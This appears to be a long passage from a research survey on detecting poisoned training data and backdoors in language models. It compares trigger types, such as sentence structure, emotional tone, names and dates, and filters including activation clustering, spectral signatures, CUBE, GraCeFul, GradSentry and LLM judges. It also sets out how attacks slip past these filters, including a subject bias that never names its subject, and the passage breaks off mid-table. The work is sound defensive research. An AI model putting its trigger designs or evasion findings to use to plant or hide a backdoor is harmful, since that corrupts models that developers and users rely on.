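| Sentence structure | The grammatical outline | Outlines, or parts of them |
| Writing style or emotional tone | The manner of writing, and often some typical words or punctuation | Categories from a style classifier; capitals, emoji and the like |
| Topic or entity with many names | The subject | Mentions, after merging the names |
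| Date or event | A year, or references to the event | Dates in a single format; mentions of the event |
| Several parts that must occur together | The combination | Pairs or larger sets of words |
| Different in every sample | Perhaps nothing visible in the input | Repetition in the outputs |

### Sentence structure

"When the film ended, the audience cheered" consists of a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Thousands of sentences have this outline without sharing a phrase. Wang and colleagues used it as a trigger in film reviews, tweets and news articles, then counted whole outlines and tested the common ones on a model. In ten runs on each dataset, their filter found the planted outline every time and flagged no innocent ones. Deleting the samples with that outline brought the attack success rate close to that of a model trained without any poisoned samples:

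| Dataset | No filter | With the filter | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.8% | 35.7% | 29.9% |
| HSOL (tweets) | 97.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| AG's News | 98.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The 29.9% in the first row probably arose because the program that rewrote the test reviews to fit the outline garbled some of them. It was not caused by a backdoor. He et al. saw the same effect with their grammatical trigger. Their clean model gave the target label to 16.9% of rewritten film reviews, but to only 2.9% of reviews with an inserted sentence. They suspect the rewriting damages the text, which would also make the poisoned samples easier for a human reader to notice.

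The syntax filter that He and colleagues built scores routes through the parse tree instead of whole outlines. It raises many false alarms because sentences have relatively few such routes, and clean and poisoned samples share many of them. At the false-alarm rates measured for grammatical triggers, the filter would delete about 3,600 to 12,500 clean samples when searching the 50,000 film reviews for 100 poisoned ones.

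Even so, filtering did not always protect the model. On AG News, the backdoor that survived both the syntax and the word filter still worked 99.5% of the time, with about 1,560 poisoned articles left in the data. On QNLI, the dataset of question-sentence pairs, the same procedure left about 100 poisoned pairs, and the backdoor worked 19% of the time in BERT and 60% of the time in RoBERTa, a similar model with better accuracy on the task.

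Whole outlines seem to be the better unit, though Wang and colleagues ran an easy test, apparently with a poisoning rate of 10%. To catch a smaller attack, the filter would need a lower cut-off, so it would have to test many more ordinary outlines and rewrite samples to fit each one. Wang and colleagues found that this rewriting was already the slowest part of their method.

### Writing style and emotional tone

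The same filter found a Bible-like writing style in all ten runs on each of the three datasets, again without false alarms. The style classifier already had a category for the planted style, so the result doesn't show whether the filter would find styles outside the classifier's categories. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) adds informal, legal and structured writing to the biblical, poetic and Shakespearean styles of earlier work. Informal and legal writing are common in clean text, so a count of these categories would include a lot of it.

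Some styles used as triggers have their own vocabulary. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors, includes a trigger that is a request rewritten in the slang of young internet users. One example contains "fam", "ngl" and "no cap". A word count could find these expressions if they are rare in the reference corpus.

An emotional tone used as a trigger is harder to reduce to particular words. Liu and colleagues poisoned training sets with requests reworded in, for example, a hostile or humble tone, with their meaning unchanged. They then measured how often ONION, the filter that looks for surprising words, gave a randomly chosen poisoned sample a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50%. ONION scored 57% on news articles, 65% on general instructions and 49% on a set of questions.

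Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned the tone itself or only its visible signs. These are the average attack success rates for four models on 500 requests:

| Input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0% |
| Ordinary request with capitals | 3.4% |
| Ordinary request with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Ordinary request with emoji | 31.0% |
| Ordinary request with all three | 45.3% |
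| Emotional request | 98.4% |
| Emotional request with all three signs reduced or removed | 93.1% |

The models had mostly learned the tone. In a separate test, rewriting emotional requests in neutral language brought the success rate to zero.

The visible signs could still help a filter, because it only has to find the poisoned samples, and some of them contained capitals or runs of exclamation marks. The filter could count how often each sign appears with a particular output. It would have to work on the original text, not the normalised copy. Liu and colleagues did not try this, so its miss rate is unknown.

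The poisoning was easier to detect in the outputs than in the inputs. In the general instruction data, 364 of about 36,400 samples were poisoned, and all 364 had the same target sentence as their response. Counting repeated sentences in the responses would probably have exposed that sentence, whatever the tone of the requests. An attack designed to produce varied responses would not leave this repetition in the data.

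### A subject with many names

Suppose an attacker poisons 100 film reviews that mention one actor, using 20 different names and descriptions in five reviews each. If all 100 reviews are positive and no clean review uses any of these expressions, each expression has a z-score of only 2.2. Replacing them all with a single label before calculating the score raises it to 10. Programs called entity linkers do this, but they make mistakes, especially with indirect descriptions such as "the man who played the captain".

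*ToxScreen* includes a trigger phrase that never occurs in the training data. The poisoned samples refer to Joe Biden with expressions such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the test uses "Joe Biden". Hughes and colleagues report that their strongest attempts to stop models from refusing harmful requests succeeded 72% to 82% of the time. Those attempts used models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and the trigger was either a single token or this set of synonyms.

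A developer who searched the training data for "Joe Biden" would find none of these samples, but a count of single words could find "Biden", which recurs in several of the synonyms. Deleting the samples that contain the synonyms prevents the model from learning the backdoor, even if the developer never guesses the final trigger.

The model may also respond to more than the attacker planted. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the Biden backdoor, in up to 97% of tests. The model had apparently learned something closer to "prominent American politician". Variety in the poisoned samples may encourage this. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by contrast, every poisoned sample cited the same section of the same internet standard. Tests with 42 phrases supported a narrower generalisation than the initial hypothesis, which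 was that the model would respond to any citation of that kind.

Another *ToxScreen* backdoor has no inserted phrase. Its poisoned samples pair ordinary questions about Elon Musk with negative answers about him. In the most successful version, 55% to 100% of answers that discussed him were negative, depending on the model. A name count would find Musk in the poisoned samples, but also in much honest text, some of it critical. A filter would have to compare the sentiment of answers about him with that of answers about similar people, and even a large difference could reflect public opinion.

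Wang and colleagues tried their filter on a similar attack, which made a 7-billion-parameter model negative about Joe Biden. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 44.5% without the filter and zero with it. The filter barely changed the general quality of the answers. If it flagged the name, it presumably also deleted some honest questions about Biden. A developer might accept that loss for one politician but not for thousands of public figures.

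A filter that counts names only in the English part of a dataset could miss poisoned samples in other languages that plant a backdoor that works in English. Liu and colleagues cite *TuBA* (2025), which found that poisoned samples in one or two languages could plant a behaviour in others.

### Dates and events

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists several time-dependent backdoors. The best known, from Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments, responds to a year stated in the prompt. The year is a short string, so this trigger is barely abstract. Liu and colleagues put "Current year: 2024" at the start of each poisoned prompt, and a phrase count would easily find that phrase.

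The filter has to count the year separately from the words around it. In *ToxScreen*, the poisoned prompts give the year as 2027 and the matching clean prompts give it as 2026, so "the year is" appears with both kinds of output. A trigger might also be any date after a certain day. A filter could convert every date to a single format and test each possible cutoff date. Ten years contain about 3,650 cutoff dates, which adds little to the tens of thousands of words the filter already tests.

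A backdoor that needed no date in the input would be much harder to find, but it would have to rely on the model's own estimate of the date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this by asking models for the current year and by inferring it from the verb tense the models used for events in different years. Both estimates were within one year of the end of the model's later training data.

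Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases but the verb-tense estimate in only 1.7%. A model evidently has no internal clock that moves forward after training, so an attacker who wants a backdoor to activate on a future date probably needs the input to contain a date or some news. If the trigger is a news event, people will describe it in many ways, and the filter has to merge those descriptions as it would merge different names for the same person.

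### Several parts that must occur together

In a composite backdoor, no single part of the trigger is enough to activate it. Liu and colleagues tested one that needed "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the accompanying text. It succeeded on 86% to 92% of general instructions, depending on the model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses sets of up to five ordinary words from a professional field as triggers, and the words can appear in any order and anywhere in the request. Larger sets make accidental activation less likely.

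They also make the combination easier to detect. Suppose an attacker uses one, two or three ordinary words, puts them in 100 film reviews and labels all of these positive. Each word also occurs in 5,000 innocent reviews, independently of the others and of the labels. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words and the usual correction for the number of tests, the scores are:

| Words in the trigger | Innocent reviews with all of them | z-score | Combinations to test | Cut-off |
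|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 28,000 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 500 | 4.1 | 392 million | 6.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 8.2 | 3.7 trillion | 7.8 |

Only the three-word trigger passes its cut-off. The number of innocent uses falls tenfold with each extra word, while the cut-off rises slowly. The advantage would be smaller in real text, because words about the same subject tend to occur together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* deliberately uses words that occur together, which keeps the requests natural.

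The filter can skip most of the trillions of combinations. A combination cannot occur in more reviews than its rarest word, so the filter can first drop every word that occurs in fewer reviews than the cut-off. On SST-2, the 0.25% cut-off that Wang and colleagues tried would reduce the possible pairs of words from 114 million to about 257,000. A lower cut-off would keep more words, and sets of four or five words would still take a lot of computation to count in long documents.

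*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* describes two backdoors whose triggers are not just words in a single input. One has a trigger spread over separate steps of reasoning, each harmless alone. The other keeps a record of earlier triggers and acts only after a delay. A filter that counts word combinations within each sample might miss both.

### A different trigger in every sample

Kim and Lee mention an attack in which the trigger is paraphrasing by a particular language model. The wording differs in every sample, but all the samples share that model's style. A developer could train a classifier to recognise the style. However, honest suppliers also use language models to write or tidy their data, so a whole clean file might have the same style.

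Repetition in the outputs may still reveal poisoned examples that have no fixed trigger phrase, unless the outputs vary too. For example, a backdoor could make a model subtly rude whenever a particular paraphrasing model has reworded the request. The poisoned examples need not repeat any unusual phrase in their prompts or outputs.

### Choosing the features in advance

Every filter described above counts a feature that the developer has to choose in advance. He and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their features for known attacks, and they expect attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other. They also note that a filter doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, since their word filter caught most of the samples with grammatical triggers. A developer can't rely on this, though, because the syntax filter missed about half or more of the samples with rare-word triggers.

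Testing every kind of feature would raise the z-score cut-off only a little, but it would probably remove more clean data, because each kind also has real, innocent correlations with the outputs. On AG News with the grammatical trigger, the word filter alone removed 12.1% of clean articles and the syntax filter alone removed 7.3%. Running the syntax filter first and then the word filter removed 32.1%, more than the two separate figures combined, possibly because the first filter changes the spread of scores used to set the second filter's cut-off.

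Even if filters did not affect each other in this way, ten independent filters that each remove 5% of clean samples would together remove about 40%. They would also more often remove certain kinds of writing, such as angry complaints, slang or questions about politicians, and a model needs examples of these to respond to them well.

Searching a finished model for any condition that changes its output will produce many false alarms, because models have countless harmless conditions of this kind. In a companion post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues note that the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, much as a trigger would. They conclude that a defender has to start from a specific behaviour of concern.

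The same approach would help a data filter. A developer could list the most harmful outputs, such as unfamiliar commands or compliance with dangerous requests, and test every input feature against only those. This would avoid many of the false alarms from harmless outputs, but it would miss any target behaviour the developer had not listed.

### Whether abstract triggers are practical

Wang and colleagues exclude triggers that differ from input to input, arguing that they are too abstract for a model to memorise in ordinary training and that attacks using them have low success rates unless the attacker also controls the training. If they are right, an attacker who can only contribute data has to use a trigger with some element that repeats across inputs and can be counted.

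Their own experiments partly fit this view. On BERT, fixed words and sentences succeeded 100% of the time, a sentence structure 90% to 98%, and the Bible-like style 72% to 84%. But 2026 results on larger models contradict the view as a general claim. Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who only supplies data, and their emotional-tone backdoor succeeded at least 98% of the time on four models with about 7 billion parameters. On the set of questions, 55 poisoned samples were enough for 100% success.

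In the general instruction data, the emotional trigger worked far more often than a rare string, which succeeded at most 1% of the time. This probably understates what a fixed trigger can do, because Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen samples to plant one in a model of similar size. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that abstract triggers are harder to learn. Liu and colleagues found that an unpoisoned model already represents emotional and neutral requests differently. A large model may therefore easily use a feature that is hard to define in a filter.

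*ToxScreen* reports more mixed results. The backdoor about Elon Musk worked in all six models, but attempts to make a model's tone negative reached only 5% and 8% in two of them. Most of the models had a poisoning rate of 10%, which came to fewer than 200 samples because the datasets were small. An outside attacker might succeed with a similar number in a larger dataset, since the number of poisoned samples usually matters more than their share.

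Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran more than 1,000 evaluations and found that topic triggers were generally better than token triggers at making a model negative about a subject, but neither kind was good at making it positive. The attacker in their study builds the model and can poison as much of the data as they like, so these results do not show what an outsider could achieve.

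There is stronger evidence for another objection, that abstract triggers go off by accident. Emoji alone set off the emotional backdoor in 31% of tests, and the names of other presidents set off the Biden backdoor. But the Musk backdoor produced negative answers in at most 3% of tests when Musk was not the subject.

Whether accidental triggering matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a model to disparage a politician wants it to do so in every conversation about that person. But accidental triggering can expose a backdoor that the attacker needs to keep hidden. If one request in 200 is angry, a test with 10,000 ordinary requests will include about 50 angry ones, and a model with the emotional backdoor would answer nearly all of them with the same strange sentence.

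## Filters that use a model's internal signals

A developer who cannot guess which feature to count can use a neural network to find samples that share it. The network converts each sample into long lists of numbers called activations and makes its prediction from the last list. If the network has learned to respond to a hostile tone, hostile samples should produce similar activations even if they have no words in common. A filter can then look for a group of samples with similar activations.

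### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a backdoored model can reach the same answer in two ways. It labels a clean review "positive" because of the praise in it, but labels a hostile review with "plimvar" "positive" because of the trigger. The activations should reflect this difference. The method has five steps:

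1. Train a model on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training sample through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the samples by label.
4. Within each label, compress the activations to about ten numbers per sample.
5. Split the samples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that keeps the squared distances within each cluster small.

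K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The one that takes the least compute compares the sizes of the clusters. In their experiments, clean labels split fairly evenly (70/30 at worst), while a small poisoned group produced a small cluster. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to label that cluster. If most of the new labels differ from the original ones, the cluster is probably poison.

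In their one text experiment, they added the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them "negative". The method split all the reviews labelled "negative" into clusters of 4,798 and 479, separating clean from poisoned reviews without error. A new model trained without the smaller cluster classified 95% of those reviews as positive. A list of the cluster's typical words included the trigger, alongside "good" and "fun", so a person could see what the attacker had done.

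That test was easy, since about 9% of the reviews with the target label were poisoned and a word count would have found the trigger.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a model on the suspect data and examine each label separately, but they rank samples instead of clustering them. They average the activations for a label, then find the direction in which the samples differ most from that average. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along this direction:

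$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here R(x_i) is the list of activations for sample i, R̄ is the average list, and v is the main direction of variation. The developer guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, deletes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring samples from each label, and trains a new model. With a limit of 100, the filter would delete 150 film reviews from each label, so at least 200 of the 300 deleted reviews would be clean.

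Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 per label. When they added 250 poisoned images to a label, the filter left between 0 and 57 of them. It left 57 for the backdoor that the model had learned least well, which worked on 74% of images before filtering and 2% after retraining.

Their mathematics also shows why small attacks are harder to find. Suppose a share ε of the samples with one label is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average poisoned and the average clean activations. The variation among all the samples, written as a covariance matrix Σ, is

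$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

Only the last term comes from the gap between the two groups, and it shrinks almost in proportion to ε. If that term is small, the main direction of variation will be unrelated to the trigger, such as the difference between reviews of comedies and reviews of war films. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared length of Δ is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. When ε is 10%, the two averages must be about 8σ apart. "Plimvar" is in 100 of the 25,000 positive reviews, or 0.4%, so it would need a gap of about 39σ. The method may work with a smaller gap, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

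Both methods also rely on poisoned samples having the wrong label, because a mislabelled sample still resembles the class it came from. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that looked like ordinary members of their labelled class. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the filter could flag 135. It caught none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half for one pair. Clean-label text attacks, such as adding "plimvar" only to favourable reviews, may cause the same problem.

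### CUBE and the first tests on text

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) introduced CUBE, a clustering filter designed for text. CUBE trains the target model for one pass over the suspect data, then compresses each sample's last hidden state and clusters the results. Its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups without requiring the number of groups to be set in advance. CUBE treats outlying samples as poison, deletes them and retrains the model.

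The two older methods did much worse on text than on images. He and colleagues tested them on four datasets with 20% of the samples poisoned. Spectral signatures missed between 51% and 81% of the poisoned samples. In all twelve experiments, it removed poisoned and clean samples at rates within about two percentage points of each other, so deleting samples at random would have worked about as well.

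Activation clustering missed only 0.7% to 7.7% of the poisoned film reviews. On AG News, it missed over 99% of the poisoned articles and deleted 32% to 47% of the clean ones, which raised the poisoning rate. The filter may have failed on AG News because the 21,600 poisoned articles made up nearly half of the articles labelled "Sports", so a rule that deletes the smaller cluster could easily delete the clean one.

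### The failure at low poisoning rates

When He and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate on QNLI, with the grammatical pattern as the trigger, activation clustering failed almost completely at the two lowest rates:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples | Miss rate of clustering | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 99.3% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 100% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
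| 10% | 10,000 | 24.7% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 2.6% | 99.1% | 35.3% |

The word-based z-score missed only 0.4% of the poisoned samples at a 1% poisoning rate. Even at a 10% rate, clustering removed only three quarters of them, and the roughly 2,500 that remained were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time.

The term ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ also helps explain this failure. K-means splits the data in whichever way most reduces the spread within clusters. Separating the poisoned samples reduces that spread by an amount proportional to ε(1−ε), so when few samples are poisoned, cutting the clean data in half reduces it more.

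He et al. tested DAN, a filter that compares the activations of suspect samples with those of trusted clean samples. At a 20% poisoning rate, DAN missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned samples in eleven of twelve experiments. On QNLI, however, it missed 72% at a 1% poisoning rate and 75% at 5%.

CUBE has the same weakness. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) poisoned 0.3% of SST-2 with six different attacks, and CUBE lowered their success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested it on 55 poisoned samples in TREC, a set of questions:

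| Trigger | Poison removed | Clean samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two words that must occur together | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Grammatical pattern | 0% | 15.0% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 0% | 5.2% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 0% | 9.1% |
| Emotional tone | 0% | 0.02% |

Liu and colleagues say CUBE failed on the emotional trigger because emotional samples overlap with clean ones. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that emotional requests form separate groups in a model's activations. The low number of poisoned samples explains the failure better, because CUBE also missed every sample with either of the fixed phrases.

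### GraCeFul

The older filters need a model that has already been trained on the poisoned data. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using gradients. A sample's gradient lists how each parameter would have to change for the model to fit that sample better, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Gradients also work for free text, which may have no labels to cluster within.

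GraCeFul uses only the gradient of the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the open model Llama-2-7B, this gradient is a grid of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of slow and fast waves. It keeps the slowest 1/64 of the waves and compresses them to 32 numbers per sample. It then divides the samples into two clusters and deletes the samples in the smaller one.

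Wu and colleagues chose slow waves because earlier work had found that models learn a backdoor's simple rule faster than a normal task, and that the difference shows up at low frequencies. That work did not concern the order of tokens in a vocabulary, which is fairly arbitrary, so the main evidence for this step is the method's results.

The researchers tested GraCeFul on Llama-2-7B and a similar model, Vicuna-7B, using four question-answering datasets: WebQA, with 3,401 training samples, and FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA, with 5,000 each. They poisoned 10% of the samples. The triggers were four rare strings, the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", or two ordinary words in different parts of the prompt. The poisoned samples were designed to make the model answer correctly and then tell the user to click a malicious link.

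GraCeFul missed 11% to 13% of the poisoned samples on WebQA and at most 2.2% on the other three datasets. Judging by the published scores, it deleted almost no clean samples. The attack success rate fell to zero on all four datasets, even though about 40 poisoned samples remained in WebQA, apparently too few for the backdoor to work.

CUBE caught all the poison on Llama-2-7B but, judging by its scores, also deleted between about 10% and 66% of the clean samples. On WebQA, this reduced the model's accuracy from about 47% to 38%.

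How well the filter works depends on which layer the gradients come from. When Wu and colleagues used gradients from the last attention layer instead of the output layer, the filter still stopped every attack on FreebaseQA. When they used gradients from the first attention layer, the attacks succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

### GradSentry

GraCeFul always deletes a cluster, so it also deletes data when nobody has attacked. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, replaced the clustering with a score that the filter calculates for each sample separately. It starts from the same output-layer gradient and keeps the first eighth of its rows and columns. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, then breaks this grid into independent directions and gives the strength σ_j of each one. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest and calculates how evenly the total strength is spread among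 them:

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}$$

This quantity, the spectral entropy, is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score higher, because the model learns both its normal task and the link between trigger and target from them. To set the cut-off, the filter draws a smooth curve of all the scores and looks for a valley between a low peak and a high one. If it finds no clear valley, it uses 0.7.

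They used the same four datasets and the same malicious link, and added a Bible-like style as a fourth trigger. With 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 experiments on Llama-2-7B. Its scores imply false alarm rates of about 8% to 10% on WebQA and under 1% elsewhere. It also deleted much less than the clustering filters when the data contained no poison:

| Clean dataset | Removed by CUBE | Removed by GraCeFul | Removed by GradSentry |
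|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own filter, GradSentry, by padding the prompts with harmless text and keeping more of the correct answer before the malicious link, but it still caught everything. They did not test an attacker who optimises the samples against the entropy score, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

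### Whether the tests were realistic

Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry caught all the poisoned samples at every rate. At 1%, the datasets contained only 34 or 50 poisoned samples. Backdoors in fine-tuned models have worked with 50 to 90, so the test included a realistic number. GradSentry is an advance on activation clustering, which failed with 5,000 poisoned samples.

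The share of poisoned samples was less realistic. In a fine-tuning set of 100,000 samples, 50 poisoned ones make up only 0.05%, and their peak in the curve of scores would probably be too small to detect. GradSentry would then use its fixed cut-off of 0.7. That suits some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, but the best cut-off for Vicuna and Pythia was often around 0.8, so 0.7 would delete more clean data than necessary.

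A bigger problem is that GradSentry may partly be measuring the length of the response. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token that the model learns to predict:

$$G = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

Here p_t is the model's prediction at position t, e_{y_t} marks the correct token, and h_t is the model's internal state. Each term adds at most one direction. If training counts only errors in the response, as is common, a five-token answer has at most five directions with nonzero strength, so its score cannot exceed ln 5/ln 16, or 0.58. Clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens. The malicious sentence adds roughly a dozen more, which is enough for a score near 1.

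Every attack in the study appended that same sentence, so the results cannot separate the effect of poison from the effect of length. Responses in ordinary instruction data are often hundreds of tokens long, so adding a dozen more would make little difference to the number of directions. A better test would use poisoned responses as long as the clean ones. The results for GraCeFul need the same check, because Wu and colleagues used the same target sentence.

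Both studies are also a weak test of whether gradients can find poison with no visible repetition, because their poisoned outputs repeat a sentence that a phrase count would catch. Poisoned samples with varied or harmless-looking outputs are harder to detect. Filters that compare text embeddings, a related kind of internal signal, failed against the poison that Draganov and colleagues designed.

Internal signals may still be a useful addition to counting. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured the traces that backdoor attacks leave in the inputs, in a model's internal features and in its parameters. Attacks that left small traces in one of these places often left larger ones in another. An attacker who makes the text look ordinary may therefore make the activations or gradients more unusual, but some attacks may be hard to detect in all three places.

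### What these filters cost

| Filter | Training on the suspect data first | Trusted clean sample | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Full | No | One forward pass per sample, then clustering |
| Spectral signatures | Full | No | One forward pass per sample, then ranking |
| DAN | Full | Yes | Comparison with clean activations |
| CUBE | One pass over the data | No | One forward pass per sample, then clustering |
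| GraCeFul | None | No | One gradient per sample, then comparison of all pairs |
| GradSentry | None | No | One gradient per sample |

All of these filters are fast enough to use for fine-tuning. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on CoQA, training took 252 minutes without a filter. GraCeFul added 40 minutes before training and CUBE added 114, although CUBE deleted so much data that training then took only 120 minutes. On faster hardware, Zhao and colleagues filtered the same dataset in about 3 minutes with GradSentry, 5 to 10 with GraCeFul and 11 to 16 with CUBE. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so filtering 50,000 short reviews would take about 17 to 42 minutes.

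GraCeFul also needs a lot of memory, a limitation that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It keeps about 2 million numbers from each sample's gradient, or roughly 41 gigabytes for 5,000 samples at four bytes per number. Comparing every pair of samples takes about 12 million comparisons for 5,000 samples and 1.25 billion for 50,000. GradSentry stores one number per sample and doesn't compare samples with each other.

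Pretraining corpora are much larger. Filters that first train the full model on the suspect data would roughly double the cost of pretraining, and comparing all pairs of a billion documents is impractical. GradSentry processed CoQA at about 12,000 tokens per second. At that speed, it would take about 26 years to process 10 trillion tokens, or about nine days with a thousand times the hardware. Most developers could not afford that much hardware, though a large company could.

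There is also no evidence that the method would work on a pretraining corpus, since Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and leave pretraining to further research. A web document has no separate response, so its gradient mixes the errors on every token, and a short malicious passage may contribute very little to it. False alarms would be another problem. Even at 0.06%, the lowest false-alarm rate in the tests on clean data, the filter would delete 600,000 clean documents from a corpus of a billion to remove perhaps 250 poisoned ones.

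## Judging or rewriting every sample with a language model

A language model can read each training sample and flag suspicious ones, which the filter then deletes. It can also paraphrase every sample, and the developer then trains on the paraphrases instead of the originals. As with filters based on activations or gradients, the developer does not have to choose a feature to count.

### What judging and paraphrasing should stop

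A language-model judge should catch what a careful human reader would notice, such as a hostile review labelled "positive", a nonsense word mid-sentence, or a download command in a reply about cooking. Like a perplexity filter, it doesn't depend on repetition, but it is much weaker when each sample looks normal by itself. If an attacker adds "I watch this 3D movie" to 100 favourable reviews, a judge that is given one review at a time cannot detect that the sentence recurs.

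Paraphrasing should break any trigger that depends on exact wording. "I watch this 3D movie" might become "I saw this film in 3D" in one review and "this is a 3D picture" in another. A planted sentence structure or writing style would probably disappear too. But a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a trigger that is a name, a date or a topic should survive, and so should a harmful response. The rewriter might drop a nonsense word like "plimvar" as a mistake or keep it as a name.

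Paraphrasing also changes every clean sample. This does little harm to film reviews, but in code, verse or quotations the exact wording matters.

### Results on ordinary poison

Draganov and colleagues tested both methods in *Phantom Transfer*, which they published in February 2026 and revised in October. They built a basic judge for a developer who suspects that the data is poisoned but doesn't know what kind of poison it contains. This judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, lists suspicious themes in 1,000 samples, then removes every sample that matches one of them. A fully informed judge receives a description of the attack, including its target and some examples.

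They also tested two versions of their word-ratio filter. The basic version compares word frequencies with those in ordinary instruction data, and the informed version compares them with those in a clean copy of the poisoned dataset, which a real developer would not have.

Both methods worked well on most of the known attacks:

| Poison | Version | Caught by word-ratio filter | Caught by judge | False alarm rate of judge |
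|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with the trigger "BadMagick" | Basic | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Informed | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two codes hidden in ordinary-looking answers | Informed | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

A judge helps most with the dishes dataset, which contained no words unusual enough for the word filter to flag. The dataset belongs to a group of attacks that use narrow, harmless-looking facts to change a model's wider behaviour. The hidden codes were an easier test than they sound, because the judge in that case, GPT-5, had the codebook.

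The basic judge's false alarms are a practical problem, since it removed 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would delete about 3,900 of the 49,900 clean film reviews. Even if it also caught all 100 poisoned ones, only 2.5% of the deleted reviews would be poisoned. In the "BadMagick" data, the false alarms were still useful, because the samples the judge wrongly flagged as backdoored contained harmful responses.

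### A leaning that never names its object

The same defences failed against the poison that Draganov and colleagues designed. Its responses come from a model with a strong positive bias towards one subject (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). The responses answer general requests briefly and never name the subject, but a model trained on them tends to acquire the bias. This is data poisoning but not a backdoor, because the model shows the bias without any trigger.

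The researchers measured the leaning by asking each trained model roughly 50 variants of "Name your favourite…" and counting how often it named the subject. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The leaning passed between models from different companies, but its strength varied a lot. After training on 20,000 poisoned samples, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

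In the main experiments, every sample was poisoned. The basic judge removed 0.1–1.2% of the samples, and the informed judge removed 1.4–5.8%. The two versions of the word-ratio filter removed 4.1–5.4%, mostly because of irrelevant features such as code formatting. Even the most effective filter missed 94.2% of the poisoned samples. The basic judge removed a smaller share of the poisoned data than of the clean dataset.

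Draganov and colleagues describe the attack as surviving eleven data-level defences. They seem to reach that number by including a control that deletes 10% of the samples at random, so there were ten real defences. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on what each one left, named the planted subject:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
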